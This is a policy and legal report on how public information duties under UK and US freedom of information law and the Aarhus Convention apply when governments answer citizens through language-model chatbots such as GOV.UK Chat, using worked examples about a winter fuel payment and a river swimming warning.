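# Public information duties when governments answer citizens through language models

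## What the state owes people who ask, and how a chatbot answers

Public information duties are what a state owes people who want information from it. The state must hand over records, publish certain material, help people with their requests and, more loosely, give correct advice about its rules. Lawmakers wrote most of these duties with documents and officials in mind. Governments now also use information chatbots, which answer questions about rules and services but don't decide anyone's case. The newer ones run on a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that writes its answer word by word, so two people who ask the same question may get differently worded answers. The main example here is GOV.UK Chat, which the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) officially launched in the government's phone app in May 2026.

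### One question, three routes

A British pensioner with a pension of £33,000 a year might ask whether she has to repay her winter fuel payment, money from the state towards heating, because she has heard that people on higher incomes must. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which explains tax to people who can't afford an adviser, asked GOV.UK Chat almost exactly this question while testing it for *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

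Suppose she sends it to the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), as a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act gives anyone the right to learn whether an authority holds the recorded information they describe, and to receive it. HMRC surely has records about the charge, but it may have none that settles whether this pensioner owes it, and it need not write one. Authorities "don't have to make up an answer", according to *Finding and preparing the information*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the Act's regulator. The US Department of Justice has similarly advised that American agencies have no duty to answer written questions, unless a question amounts to a request for particular records. The UK right also covers inaccurate information, which still counts as held under the ICO's *Determining whether we hold information*, though an authority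 that fears giving a false picture should explain this to the requester.

If a taxpayer phones HMRC instead, the adviser can ask about her other income. HMRC tells its staff to find out as much as possible before advising, because advice without all the facts risks misleading people. If the adviser still gets it wrong, she may not be able to hold HMRC to the answer. *ADML1200*, a page of HMRC's internal manual, says that advice wrong in law does not generally bind the department. It allows exceptions under the public law rule of legitimate expectation, which can hold an authority to a clear assurance. LITRG's *Finding tax information on GOV.UK* says that a caller who gave full and frank information should be able to rely on the reply, but may have to produce evidence that the call took place.

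GOV.UK Chat replies in seconds. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, it has no access to personal data that users gave other government services, so its only information about them is what they type. GDS's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), states that the tool "does not attempt to provide advice". Before using it, people must also accept the terms in GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), which make them responsible for checking whether its answers are accurate.

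### Four duties

The duty to disclose is the duty to give people the information they ask for if it is already on record ("held information"). If someone asks a council for correspondence about a cleaning contract, the ICO would expect the council to search its finance and procurement records.

The duty to publish needs no request. US federal agencies must print their rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and must post certain other material online, including "frequently requested" records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*. (Environmental information law, the subject of the next section, has publication duties of its own.)

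The duty to assist covers helping people make a request and find what they need. Canada's federal access law requires institutions to make every reasonable effort to assist a requester and to respond "accurately and completely". In one case, a requester listed specific documents missing from a reply, and the department told the requester to file a new request. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada called this a complete failure to meet the duty. The requirement to respond "accurately and completely" applies to requests for records, not to government answers in general.

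The duty to give correct advice is looser. *Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) notes that many US agencies have a duty to explain the law as well as enforce it, but that duty doesn't settle what happens when the explanation is wrong. In Britain, the clearest wording is in the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Principles of Good Administration*, which says public bodies should give information and, if appropriate, advice that is "clear, accurate, complete, relevant and timely". The Ombudsman uses this standard to judge complaints, but it is not a right that a person can enforce in court. The New Zealand Ombudsman's *NZ Superannuation Corporation provided incorrect advice incurring loss to complainant* describes a case in which a pension body's wrong advice lost the complainant money. The body offered an ex gratia payment, which is made without accepting a legal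 obligation to pay.

Access laws mostly protect access to records, while most people who contact a government want an answer about their own situation. *Asking for more* (Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that UK government departments received 46,545 freedom of information requests in 2025. HMRC alone handles about 100,000 phone calls a day, according to a government review cited by Computer Weekly. Many of those calls must be about late refunds and lost passwords, but even if only half were questions about the rules, HMRC would get more of these questions in a day than all departments get records requests in a year.

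The kind of question differs too. In *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the UK's technology department, DSIT, expects GOV.UK Chat to handle the question "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" A published page can answer the first half, but the answer to the second depends on the person. In the comments under the GDS launch announcement, a reader applying for citizenship asked whether the photo on the form should show the applicant or the referees. People who ask such questions depend mainly on the duty to give correct advice, which seems to have the least legal support.

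### From question to answer

Older government chatbots were rule-based. Staff wrote every reply in advance and the software picked one by keyword. A reply could be wrong or useless, but the software could not generate a new one (UNC School of Government, *Unpacking the Potential Risks of Generative AI Chatbots on Local Government Websites*). A chatbot that runs on a language model writes a new reply each time. GOV.UK Chat does this in roughly the following steps, drawn from DSIT's public record of the October 2025 pilot version and GDS's later engineering account, *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

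1. Before anyone asks anything, GDS filters the government website. From more than 700,000 pages it removes document types likely to contain personal data, along with material that suits a chatbot badly, and keeps about 100,000. Software splits these at their headings into some 700,000 passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an editor changes a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the index.
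2. A question arrives. Software rejects it if it contains something like an email address or a card number. A language model then sorts it: a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that official guidance can answer. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask what the user means.
3. Next comes retrieval, the step that fetches official text for the model to work from. Software turns the question into numbers as well and looks for the passages closest in meaning, so a user who types "heating payment" can reach a page about winter fuel. A second ranking favours current and authoritative types of document.
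4. The model receives the question, the retrieved passages and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is normally hidden from users. Here the instructions include using only GOV.UK guidance and ignoring what the model absorbed in training. The model writes a draft.
5. Another pass through a language model checks the draft for tone, quality, personal data and anything that amounts to advice. The system can withhold a draft that fails.
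6. The user sees the answer, links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check.

The instruction to ignore training data does not remove anything the model has learned, so the model may still draw on it. The UNC School of Government judges that retrieval makes a chatbot far more likely to be right but does not fully prevent false or misleading output.

The reminder at the end matters more than it may seem to. In the human review entry of DSIT's record, the reviewer is the user, whom GDS encourages to read the linked pages. GDS staff do study logged conversations, but their corrections come too late for someone who has already acted on an answer. The UNC School of Government asks whether a chatbot is still useful if people must verify what it tells them. It probably is for someone who had no idea which page to look for, but someone who wanted to avoid reading the page gains much less.

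### Where errors enter

A chatbot's answer can be wrong because the official page it draws on is out of date or inaccurate. LITRG warns that GOV.UK guidance is sometimes over-simplified or inaccurate, and that editors sometimes change it "silently". In its general *Terms and conditions*, GDS does not guarantee that the website is current, accurate or complete. If a chatbot faithfully repeats an incorrect page, its answer is wrong despite having perfect groundedness, the term for how closely an answer keeps to the retrieved pages.

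GDS sensibly scores groundedness, factual accuracy and factual completeness separately, but it defines factual accuracy as agreement with GOV.UK sources, so an answer copied from an outdated page could count as accurate. In this report, an answer is accurate only if it is true under the rules in force, which is a stricter test.

Retrieval can also fetch the wrong page. The state makes Cold Weather Payments too, and a search for "heating payment" could plausibly return that page. The model would then summarise the wrong scheme, perhaps accurately, and give a working link to it. In some cases the right page isn't available to fetch. GOV.UK Chat answers tax questions from HMRC's public guidance but not its more technical staff manuals, as ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* points out, so it may not suit complex questions.

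Even when the system retrieves the right page, the model can drop a condition while shortening the text, or invent something. GDS calls invention hallucination, which *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains to users as confidently providing false information. Outsiders often cannot tell which failure caused a wrong answer. When LITRG asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, GOV.UK Chat replied that no tax would arise. But the law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may well be due. Retrieval may have missed the relevant page, or the model may have left out the rule, but the cause of the error does not change how much tax the giver owes.

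Refusals also belong on the list, even though they give no false information, because someone who takes a refusal to mean that no help exists may stop looking. GDS reasonably prefers a partial answer or none to a misleading one. But *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that during the website pilot, some people whose questions were within the tool's scope got no answer only because of how they had phrased them. GDS added the clarifying questions in response.

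### True in every sentence

Accuracy is about whether what an answer contains is true. Completeness is about whether it includes every condition and exception that would change what the person should do. Here is a reply to the pensioner, made up for illustration:

> HMRC recovers the winter fuel payment from people whose income is over £35,000. Your pension is £33,000. That is below the threshold.

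All three sentences are true. But if she also has £4,000 a year in taxable rent, her total income is £37,000, and HMRC wants the payment back. The reply contains no false statement she could point to, but it would lead most readers in her position to do the wrong thing because it omits one short condition, that all taxable income counts.

The answer LITRG got opened with "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment", which is false for anyone with enough other income. It then suggested checking whether income was over the threshold, and linked to the right page. LITRG worries that people will stop reading after the first line. Counting the correct statements in the answer would miss this problem, because a count ignores their order.

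Incomplete answers are apparently common among the failures. When assessors mark a GOV.UK Chat answer as inaccurate, GDS reports, the chatbot has often dealt with some aspects of the question and missed others. (How often answers fail at all is a matter for the later section on measurement.)

Listing every exception would make the reply as long as the guidance. A phone adviser avoids this by asking "Any other income?" and then giving only the part that applies. Chatbots can, in principle, do something similar. Kowalczyk's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* describes logs from a retrieval system connected to all GOV.UK content, in which answering immediately could misinterpret what the user needed. However, GOV.UK Chat's clarifying questions are for ambiguous wording. The pensioner's question is clearly worded but lacks a fact, and it is uncertain whether the feature would detect that.

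Some of the missing conditions will have been left out of official explanations before any chatbot was involved. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word for official explanations that present the law as clear and simple without flagging its complexity. According to the UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain*, they had compared US tax publications with the tax law and found that the publications played down exceptions and simplified standards, so that some taxpayers give up deductions they could have claimed. They argue that automated tools add to the pressure to simplify, because people expect even simpler explanations from them than from a printed guide. If they are right, better models will only partly solve the problem of missing conditions.

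### Who stands between the person and the rules

The same pensioner could have asked ChatGPT or Gemini. According to the consumer organisation Which?, commercial assistants like these draw on a broad mix of outside content that can be outdated or incorrect. GOV.UK Chat works from government guidance, but the underlying model can be the same as a commercial assistant's. It runs on Claude, which Anthropic also offers directly to the public. The four duties depend on who operates the tool. A public body picks GOV.UK Chat's sources, writes its system prompt and puts its name on the answer. A company running its own assistant is not ordinarily a public authority and owes the pensioner none of the four duties. The state's duty to publish still has some effect, since the company's assistant may be reading official pages, but GDS disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of other people's products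 that reuse its content.

Officials can also use a language model themselves, to search guidance or draft a reply. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) accepts that AI, "used responsibly", could help authorities handle requests. The person still deals with an official, who has the same duties as before and can ask about the rent and catch a bad draft before it goes out. How much this protects the person depends on whether the official has the time and knowledge to check the model's output.

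## The Aarhus Convention and environmental information

In much of Europe, people have stronger rights to information about the environment than to most other information the state holds. They don't have to give a reason for asking, authorities must publish a good deal of it without being asked, and EU and UK law requires some of it to be accurate. Most of these rights come from the Aarhus Convention, a treaty concluded in Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998 under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The EU and all 27 of its member states are parties, according to the European Commission, and so is the UK.

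The Aarhus Convention defines environmental information broadly. The official UK text, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), defines it as information in any material form on the state of air, water, soil, landscape and wildlife, on things likely to affect them (such as noise, a pollutant or a policy), and on human health where the environment affects it. A bacteria count from a river qualifies, and so would the pollution limits in the permit for the sewage works upstream.

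A Compliance Committee hears complaints, including from members of the public, that a country has broken the treaty. Its findings are the closest thing the treaty has to case law. It seems too strong to consider them binding beyond dispute once the Meeting of the Parties, the treaty's governing body, has endorsed them, as Schneider and Andrusevych (2026) do in *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025*. When the parties met in November 2025, the UK reserved its position on any new interpretation of its obligations that might arise from the compliance decisions, according to the Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025).

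### What the Convention requires

Article 3(2) requires each country to "endeavour to ensure" that officials assist people who seek information, so a country must try but need not succeed. The UK's Environmental Information Regulations 2004, which put the Convention's access rules into domestic law, impose a firmer duty. An authority must give advice and assistance, so far as it is reasonable to expect this, to applicants and "prospective applicants", including people who haven't yet worked out what to ask for.

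Article 4 gives people the right to request environmental information from public authorities. The authority must supply it as soon as possible and within a month, or within two months if the volume and complexity of the material justify the delay. It must provide copies of the actual documents if the requester wants them. It must also use the form the requester asks for, unless another form is reasonable or the information is already public in another form. When someone asked a Spanish authority for documents on a CD-ROM, which would have cost €13, it offered 600 pages on paper at €2.05 each, or about €1,230. The Committee found Spain in breach.

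An authority may refuse a request only on grounds that the treaty lists. For example, it may refuse if it doesn't hold the information, if the request is manifestly unreasonable or too general, or if disclosure would harm an interest such as national defence or commercial confidentiality. It must interpret the grounds based on harm narrowly and weigh the public interest in disclosure. It must also give reasons for a refusal and explain how to challenge it. An authority that doesn't hold the information must tell the requester who it thinks does, or pass the request on.

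Article 5 applies whether or not anyone asks for information. Authorities must possess and update environmental information relevant to their functions, and countries must make such information progressively available in electronic databases. Hafen (2025), writing for the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, finds that the publication duties in the treaty and in EU and national law are "usually loose and non-specific". Article 5 is much more definite about imminent threats to health or the environment. All information an authority holds that could help people prevent or reduce the harm must reach those who may be affected "immediately and without delay".

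Under Article 9(1), anyone who believes that an authority ignored, wrongly refused or "inadequately answered" their request can seek review by a court or another independent body. In the UK, the requester first asks the authority to reconsider and can then complain to the ICO, which also enforces these Regulations.

### The accuracy rule

None of these articles expressly requires the information to be accurate. The preamble recognises that authorities need "accurate, comprehensive and up-to date environmental information" to make good decisions, but a preamble mainly helps readers interpret the rest of a treaty. An authority that promptly hands over a mistaken measurement has apparently complied with Article 4.

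Directive 2003/4/EC, which carries the Convention's access rules into EU law, goes further. Its Article 8 obliges member states to ensure, "so far as is within their power", that information "compiled by them or on their behalf" is up to date, accurate and comparable. Regulation 5(4) of the UK Regulations sets the same standard for information compiled by or on behalf of the authority, but only "so far as the public authority reasonably believes".

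These limits could lead to different outcomes. "Within their power" concerns what the authority could have done, so an agency that sincerely trusted its instruments but never calibrated them might fail. The same agency would probably pass under "reasonably believes", which concerns what it thought and whether it had good grounds, if it had no reason to suspect a fault, even if a routine check would have found one.

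Regulation 5(4) also covers only information that an authority makes available on request. Article 8 has no such restriction and appears to cover published information too. A British user of a chatbot may therefore have to show that her message was a request before she can rely on the accuracy rule.

Neither rule requires an authority to vouch for figures that someone else compiled independently. An agency that passes on a water company's own sewage data, for example, has not promised that the data are accurate.

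### A question about a river

Suppose a resident asks an environment agency's chatbot on a Saturday morning, "Is the river at Millbrook safe to swim in?" The agency tests the water every week. Monday's sample was clean, and the chatbot can retrieve the page that reports it. On Friday night, heavy rain washed sewage into the river, and staff posted a warning on a separate alerts page, which the chatbot does not search. The chatbot replies that the latest test found good water quality and that the river is suitable for swimming, and it links to Monday's results.

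The question clearly concerns environmental information, since it is about the state of water and its effect on health. The agency's duty to her is much less settled. No court ruling or Committee finding seems to have addressed a chatbot's answer, so the older cases have to serve as a guide.

### Has she made a request?

The Convention sets almost no formal requirements for requests. According to Schneider and Andrusevych, the Committee has found that a request need not mention the Convention, or even that it concerns the environment. Requiring a certified electronic signature on every emailed request would breach Article 4. Spoken requests seem to count as well, since the treaty requires a written refusal only "if the request was in writing or the applicant so requests". A typed chat message should easily qualify.

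The agency could object that the resident asked for a verdict, but the agency holds only measurements. Whether a river is "safe" depends partly on the swimmer. The agency could also point to terms of use that require formal requests to go to a different address. Its practical objection could be that if every chat message is a request, every failed chat starts a one-month deadline, and somebody has to read them all.

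The point about verdicts is weaker than it looks, because someone who asks whether a river is safe wants what the agency knows about how clean it is, and a helpful official would read the question that way. The terms of use are probably not decisive either. In a German case, the Committee found that a country should not add requirements that restrict Convention rights and have no basis in the Convention, so an authority should presumably not be able to add them through a web form.

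The concern about workload is more serious. But in a Spanish case the Committee accepted that a temporarily heavy workload can excuse some delay, but not silence. It also found that an authority can respond by at least referring the person to the right website, which a chatbot can do almost instantly. So the resident has probably made a request, although someone who types "the river stinks today" probably hasn't.

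### Copies and summaries

Under Article 4, only a person who asks for copies has a right to them. The resident asked a question instead, so the agency can reply in its own words as long as the reply conveys the information.

If she had typed "show me the latest test results for Millbrook", a generated summary would probably not be enough. In a Dutch case, the Committee found that an authority asked for copies must release the document itself, not just the environmental information extracted from it. A language model's paraphrase is further from the original than an extract, which at least keeps the original wording.

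A summary from the chatbot with a link to the test results may well suffice, since the information is already public in another form and the Committee has accepted responses that refer people to a website. But the link would have to lead to the results themselves. The Dutch case also ruled out refusing a document on the ground that a different, published document contains the same information.

She might also want the bacteria counts, not just the label "good". The closest finding is in ACCC/C/2010/53, a case against the UK, where the Committee found that raw data on the state of the air are environmental information because the treaty's definition covers "any information" and does not distinguish raw from processed data. The same reasoning should apply to water, so the agency could not treat the chatbot's label as a full answer to a request for the counts. Hafen similarly argues that the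 public includes scientists and lawyers who can work with raw data, and that a very technical format is no excuse for publishing nothing.

The Convention gives no matching right to a simple explanation. In a Romanian case, the Committee read "the form requested" as the material form, such as paper or a recording, and found no duty to translate a document into another language. Turning a table of bacteria counts into two plain sentences seems closer to translation than to a switch from paper to disc. If so, nobody can demand such explanations under Article 4, even though they are what chatbots do best, but providing them fits well with the weaker duty to assist.

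### Who compiled the answer?

If the agency "compiled" the chatbot's reply, the reply must be accurate within the limits above. To compile ordinarily means to gather material from several places into one text, which is roughly what a chatbot does when it retrieves passages and drafts from them. The agency chose the pages and wrote the system prompt, and any contractor running the software does so on the agency's behalf. The rule is probably meant to spare authorities from vouching for other people's figures. This also supports treating the agency as the compiler, since nobody outside it supplied the statement that the river was suitable for swimming.

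The agency could reasonably reply that "comparable" makes sense as a standard for measurements but very little as a standard for chat messages. Article 8 also covers measurement procedures, including sampling and analysis, so its drafters apparently had data in mind. In the UK, the agency could add that the chatbot's answer was not information it held, because the answer did not exist until the resident asked. On this view, the accuracy rule applies to Monday's test results, which were correct, but not to the chatbot's account of them.

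This defence would free the agency from the accuracy rule but expose it to a different complaint. If the reply was not held information, then the only held information the agency gave the resident was a link to Monday's results. It did not give her Friday's warning, which was the most relevant information it held. She could therefore argue under Article 9(1) that the agency had "inadequately answered" her request.

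If the accuracy rule does apply, the UK wording makes the agency's belief about the reply relevant, but that belief is hard to establish because nobody there read the reply before it went out. A tribunal would presumably ask what the agency believed about the system instead. Good test results might support a reasonable belief that any particular answer is accurate, while an agency that had never tested its chatbot could hardly claim that belief. The Millbrook agency is in a worse position than an agency of either kind, because its own staff had posted the warning the night before.

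Under the EU wording, the agency would have to show that an accurate answer was beyond its power. It could have let the chatbot search the alerts page or written a fixed reply to questions about swimming, and neither sounds difficult.

### What lies within an authority's power

*How can chatbots help to improve government information provision on EA?* (van Ravesteijn, Muspitasari and van Eck, 2025), a paper by Dutch government specialists, provides some evidence on how much an authority can do. It compares three chatbots on questions about environmental assessment (EA), the study of a project's or plan's effects on the environment. The questions came from IPLO, the national helpdesk and website that explain the Omgevingswet, the new Dutch environmental planning law, which changed the rules on environmental assessment.

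In December 2024 the team put 24 anonymised helpdesk questions to each chatbot, without follow-up questions. They scored each answer from 1 to 5, looking at correctness, then completeness, then how easy it was to understand. A score of 3 or more meant the answer was largely reliable.

| Chatbot | What it could draw on | Largely reliable answers |
|---|---|---|
| IPLO AI | About 7,000 pages of the IPLO website | 63% |
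| DemoBot Friese Aanpak, built for front-desk staff in Friesland | The new law, related legal texts and the IPLO pages | 58% |
| ChatGPT | The whole internet | 25% |

These shares correspond to 15, 14 and 6 answers out of 24. The two specialised tools differ by only one answer, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer either. ChatGPT trails both by a much wider margin.

ChatGPT sometimes relied on older laws instead of current ones, and outdated sources accounted for most of the incorrect answers. IPLO AI wrote good answers when one of its pages clearly contained the answer. When none did, it tended to draw on other pages, and it sometimes answered a question about assessing projects with the rules for assessing plans. None of the chatbots could handle questions about how to interpret the categories of project that need an assessment, because their sources lacked that information.

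These figures probably overstate how useful the chatbots are to the public. A score of 3 meant that an expert could build on the answer, which a resident can rarely do. But the test was harsh in other respects. One expert the team interviewed said that a chatbot's first answer is never correct and that users need to keep chatting to get a complete one. The models are also two years old, and a current version of ChatGPT would very likely do better at finding the law in force, though it still couldn't retrieve a page that nobody has written.

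The comparison suggests that accuracy depends heavily on things an authority controls: which sources the chatbot can use, whether they include repealed law, and whether the official pages cover what people ask. Van Ravesteijn and colleagues used some of the wrong answers to find and improve outdated or incomplete IPLO pages. An authority that left repealed rules in its chatbot's index would struggle to argue under Article 8 that it had done what it could.

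Some improvements conflict with other laws. The team wanted to give IPLO AI the helpdesk's past answers, which would have covered many of the gaps, but those answers contained personal data and details of specific projects. An authority could reasonably say that using them unedited was not within its power.

### When the chatbot does not answer

Many operators would rather have a chatbot decline a question like the resident's. The chatbot could have replied, "Sorry, I can't help with questions about swimming."

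In a case against Portugal, the Committee found that an authority cannot "defer" a request. Within the deadline, it must either provide the information or refuse and give reasons based on the treaty's list. If the resident made a request, the apology does not provide the information and is a poor refusal because it gives no permitted ground and does not mention review.

The agency could answer that it hasn't refused anything yet, because it has a month to respond and the apology came from software with no authority to decide requests. A member of staff may still write back. This is a fair point on the day of the chat, but only if staff review the questions the chatbot turns away. If nobody does, the month runs out and the agency has ignored the request, which is also a ground for review.

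An agency can avoid the problem with little effort. The apology could link to the alerts page, name the body that monitors the river if the agency does not, and offer to pass the question to a person. An apology with a link to the warning would have been far better for the resident at Millbrook than the answer she got.

### The warning, the contractor and the remedy

The emergency duty in Article 5 also applies to the sewage spill. It requires authorities to get information to people who may be affected. The treaty doesn't say which channels they must use, so the agency may think it complied by promptly posting a warning. But when the resident told the agency's chatbot that she was thinking of swimming in that river, it told her to go ahead. A court that took the purpose of the duty seriously might well find that a warning on one page is not enough when another official channel contradicts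 it.

Hiring a company to run the chatbot would probably not change these duties. In a case against Belarus, the Committee accepted that a country can delegate the upkeep and distribution of environmental information to private bodies. Those bodies then count as public authorities for access purposes, depending on national law. Confidentiality clauses in the contract would not override the right of access either. In a Ukrainian case, the Committee found that a blanket ban on disclosure in an agreement with a third party does not affect a country's duty to give access to environmental information.

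Review works better for obtaining documents than for protecting swimmers, because it can get the resident the test results or the warning only weeks after she went into the water. A complaint to the Compliance Committee is also unlikely to help with a single mistake, because the Committee does not treat one wrong decision on a request as a breach if the country has adequate review procedures. Compensation for an illness would depend on the law about wrong official answers, which this report covers in a separate section.

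### Who does the reading

A right to copies assumes that somebody will read them. In *Dawn of a new information frontier?*, Whittaker and Weaver (2025) consider how AI affects that assumption when it comes between the state and the public. They accept that AI can improve how both sides use the right to environmental information, but see a risk that it will supplant both. They also ask whether its use complies with the Convention's procedural obligations.

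The role at risk in government is presumably that of the official who works out what a person needs and finds it, while the public could lose its own role of looking at the evidence and forming a view. Whittaker (2026), in *Accessing Environmental Information From the State and Environmental Citizenship*, a paper for a conference in Dublin, concentrates on the public. The Convention envisages people who use information to take part in environmental decisions and improve them, whom Whittaker calls environmental citizens. Whittaker warns that AI may distort how people understand environmental information and displace their own agency.

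How worrying this is depends on what the person is trying to do. Most people who want to swim never intended to study laboratory results, so they lose nothing by getting a correct two-line answer. The concern is greater for someone who wants to object to a new sewage permit and relies on a chatbot's summary of a long impact assessment. The summary may leave out the assumption a hostile expert would challenge first, and a reader who never opens the assessment won't know it was there.

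The Dutch experience partly supports both sides. Van Ravesteijn and colleagues discussed the answers with a group of intended users, who particularly liked the simpler language. One participant thought short, direct answers were more reliable than long, complicated ones. Others noticed that relevant information was missing, so Whittaker should worry about readers who trust an answer because it is short.

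### AI on the Convention's agenda

UNECE's *Decision II/3 on electronic information tools and the clearing-house mechanism* (2005) gives the parties non-binding recommendations on electronic tools. They were written with websites and databases in mind, but several also fit chatbots well. The decision recommends that governments find out what users need and check whether the information provided meets those needs. It also recommends putting monitoring data online where feasible, with background information on how the data were collected. An answer such as "good water quality", with no sampling date or method, lacks that background information.

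The parties updated the recommendations in 2021. UNECE described the aim as timely, reliable and high-quality environmental information. This is a reasonable standard for a chatbot, but it does not create an enforceable right.

The EU's account of the November 2025 Meeting of the Parties does not mention AI, but it is a short summary of more than 30 decisions that focuses on disputes about compliance, elections and money, and could easily have omitted the subject. AI was under discussion by June 2026. The Council of the EU's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties (WGP 30)* (2026) refers to a thematic session on how AI and risk modelling can help authorities collect environmental information and actively disseminate it. The EU and its member states asked for new technologies to be central to the next round of work on access to information, including how they could reduce administrative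 burdens and support "fast, secure and reliable dissemination".

That statement treats AI as an aid to authorities under Article 5. It does not address Article 4 questions, such as whether a chat message is a request or whether a generated answer satisfies one. The treaty's own bodies may be slow to issue guidance. The Council of the EU reported that only about $20,000 was available for the Convention's work in 2026. The Compliance Committee's caseload has grown significantly, and the EU has accepted, as a short-term measure, that thematic sessions will replace the specialist task forces, including the one on access to information. A national court or a regulator such as the ICO may well have to rule on a chatbot's answer before any such guidance is issued.

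## Freedom of information laws and the chatbot's answer

Most questions that people type into a government chatbot aren't about the environment, so the general freedom of information laws apply to them. These laws have no accuracy rule, but they cover other records besides the chatbot's answers, including its conversation logs, system prompt and test results. Journalists have already used these laws to read what a British minister and city staff in Washington State typed into ChatGPT.

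### What the statutes give

In the UK, section 1 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 creates the duty to disclose. An authority must supply the information it holds unless an exemption applies, and normally has 20 working days to reply. The Act defines information as "information recorded in any form", which excludes anything officials know but have not recorded.

Records released under freedom of information law can be wrong. The ICO cites a case in which a requester asked how many work permits nine IT employers had obtained in 2005 and 2006. The Home Office objected that some of its data were unreliable. The tribunal called this irrelevant, because the right is "to information which is held, not information which is accurate". Section 50 lets a requester complain to the ICO, which can order an authority to disclose a record but not to correct it.

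The US Freedom of Information Act, 5 U.S.C. 552, sets out its main duties in four paragraphs. Paragraph (a)(1) requires agencies to publish certain information in the Federal Register, and (a)(2) requires them to post other material online, including policy statements, interpretations they have adopted and staff manuals that affect the public. Paragraph (a)(3) gives people the right to request records, and (a)(4) covers fees and lawsuits. A court can order an agency to produce records it has "improperly withheld", but this does not help someone who received the right record with a wrong figure in it.

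The US Freedom of Information Act doesn't require agencies to write explanations. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected an order that would have made an agency create explanatory material to go with its documents.

### When an answer counts as held

An authority may hold information that it has never written out. The ICO asks whether the authority has the "building blocks" and could put them together without special skill or judgement. In one case, a requester asked how many claims each of a group of High Court judges had struck out over four years. To answer, the Ministry of Justice would have had to go through thousands of files, which recorded strike-outs in four different ways, and add up the results. The tribunal found that the ministry held the information, because staff could easily learn to recognise the four phrases. But a hospital trust did not hold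 figures on which operations had been "successful", because deciding that took medical expertise.

The ICO's view is that searching a database doesn't create new information. A useful check is whether anyone with similar skills would get the same result from the same data.

A chatbot's retrieval step resembles a database search, and the authority plainly holds the pages it fetches. The written reply is harder to describe as held, because the model selects what to include and its selection may differ next time. HMRC probably holds no answer to the pensioner's question about her winter fuel payment when she asks it. Once the system has saved the conversation, the chatbot's reply is recorded information. Someone could obtain it through a request the next day, even if it was wrong.

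### Can a chat message be a request?

Section 8 of the UK Freedom of Information Act requires a request to be in writing, give the requester's real name and an address for correspondence, and describe the information. It need not mention the Act. Under the ICO's *What makes a valid request?*, a question can be a valid request, such as one asking a council why it approved a bar's licence. The ICO's more detailed guidance treats a public social media post as valid if the person's real name is visible, and a reply button counts as an address. A chat window that lets the authority reply seems similar enough to pass the same test.

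The name is a bigger obstacle, because few people give their name to a chatbot and a username such as @john3453 is not enough. GOV.UK Chat also rejects messages that contain an email address, so users cannot supply one.

Suppose the pensioner types, "Margaret Hill here. What guidance do HMRC staff use when they recover winter fuel payments?" She has given her name and described some records, and the chat window offers a way to reply. This is arguably a valid request, but she has sent it to GDS, which runs the chatbot, and HMRC holds the records. GDS could comply by telling her in writing that it doesn't hold them, and it would be good practice to point her to HMRC.

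The ICO lets authorities answer routine questions in the normal course of business rather than as formal requests, but expects them to consider the Freedom of Information Act as soon as the person is clearly dissatisfied. A phone adviser can hear dissatisfaction, but if someone types "that's not what I asked" to a chatbot, perhaps no member of staff will see it.

Even an invalid request has some effect under section 16, which contains the duty to assist. The ICO says that an authority should tell people who have tried and failed to make a request what their rights are and how to use them. A chatbot could do this with a fixed reply giving the right address. If it doesn't, the user has little recourse, because the ICO can only take complaints about valid requests.

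American law is simpler and stricter. A request under section (a)(3) of the Freedom of Information Act must reasonably describe the records and follow the agency's published rules on where and how to apply. A chat message therefore counts as a request only if those rules allow requests by chat.

### Can a summary replace the record?

An authority that receives a request for a document can't send a summary instead, according to the ICO's *Means of communicating information (section 11)*. Someone who asks for a document is asking for all the information in it, and a summary leaves some out.

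Unlike the Aarhus Convention, the UK Act does not guarantee a copy of the document itself. An authority asked for completed forms may send one blank form and a list of the entries. In principle it could also send a generated version that preserved every detail, but somebody would have to check that version line by line, so sending the document would usually be easier.

Section 11 lets requesters state a preference for a summary, but only when they first make the request, and the authority must comply as far as is reasonably practicable. The ICO's guidance is not entirely consistent about how much work this involves. One page says that an authority must provide a summary if it reasonably can, while another says that it need not write a new one and might cut and paste paragraphs from the original.

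Language models make the narrower reading harder to defend. What is practicable depends partly on cost, and a first draft of a summary now costs very little, although staff would still have to check it. The ICO's May 2026 guidance for public authorities, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests using AI to summarise large datasets or complicated documents and notes that section 11 may require a summary.

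The recent Upper Tribunal case *Aaron Walawalkar v The Information Commissioner & Anor* concerned recordings of 55 calls, which the Maritime and Coastguard Agency estimated would take more than 41 hours to transcribe, Local Government Lawyer reports. The requester argued that the agency should transcribe as many as it reasonably could. The judge preferred an all-or-nothing test, which asks whether the authority can practicably provide everything in the form the person wants. Speech recognition could leave staff only the checking to do, and under this test a requester could then get all the transcripts instead of none.

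The US Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to provide a record in the format requested if they can readily do so. It gives no right to a summary, and an agency that sent one in place of the record would still be withholding the record.

### Can an authority answer "ask the chatbot"?

Section 21 of the UK Act exempts information that the requester can reasonably get by other means. The ICO's *Information accessible to the applicant by other means (section 21)* says an authority should show that the public information matches the request, give precise directions to it, and consider whether that particular requester can access it.

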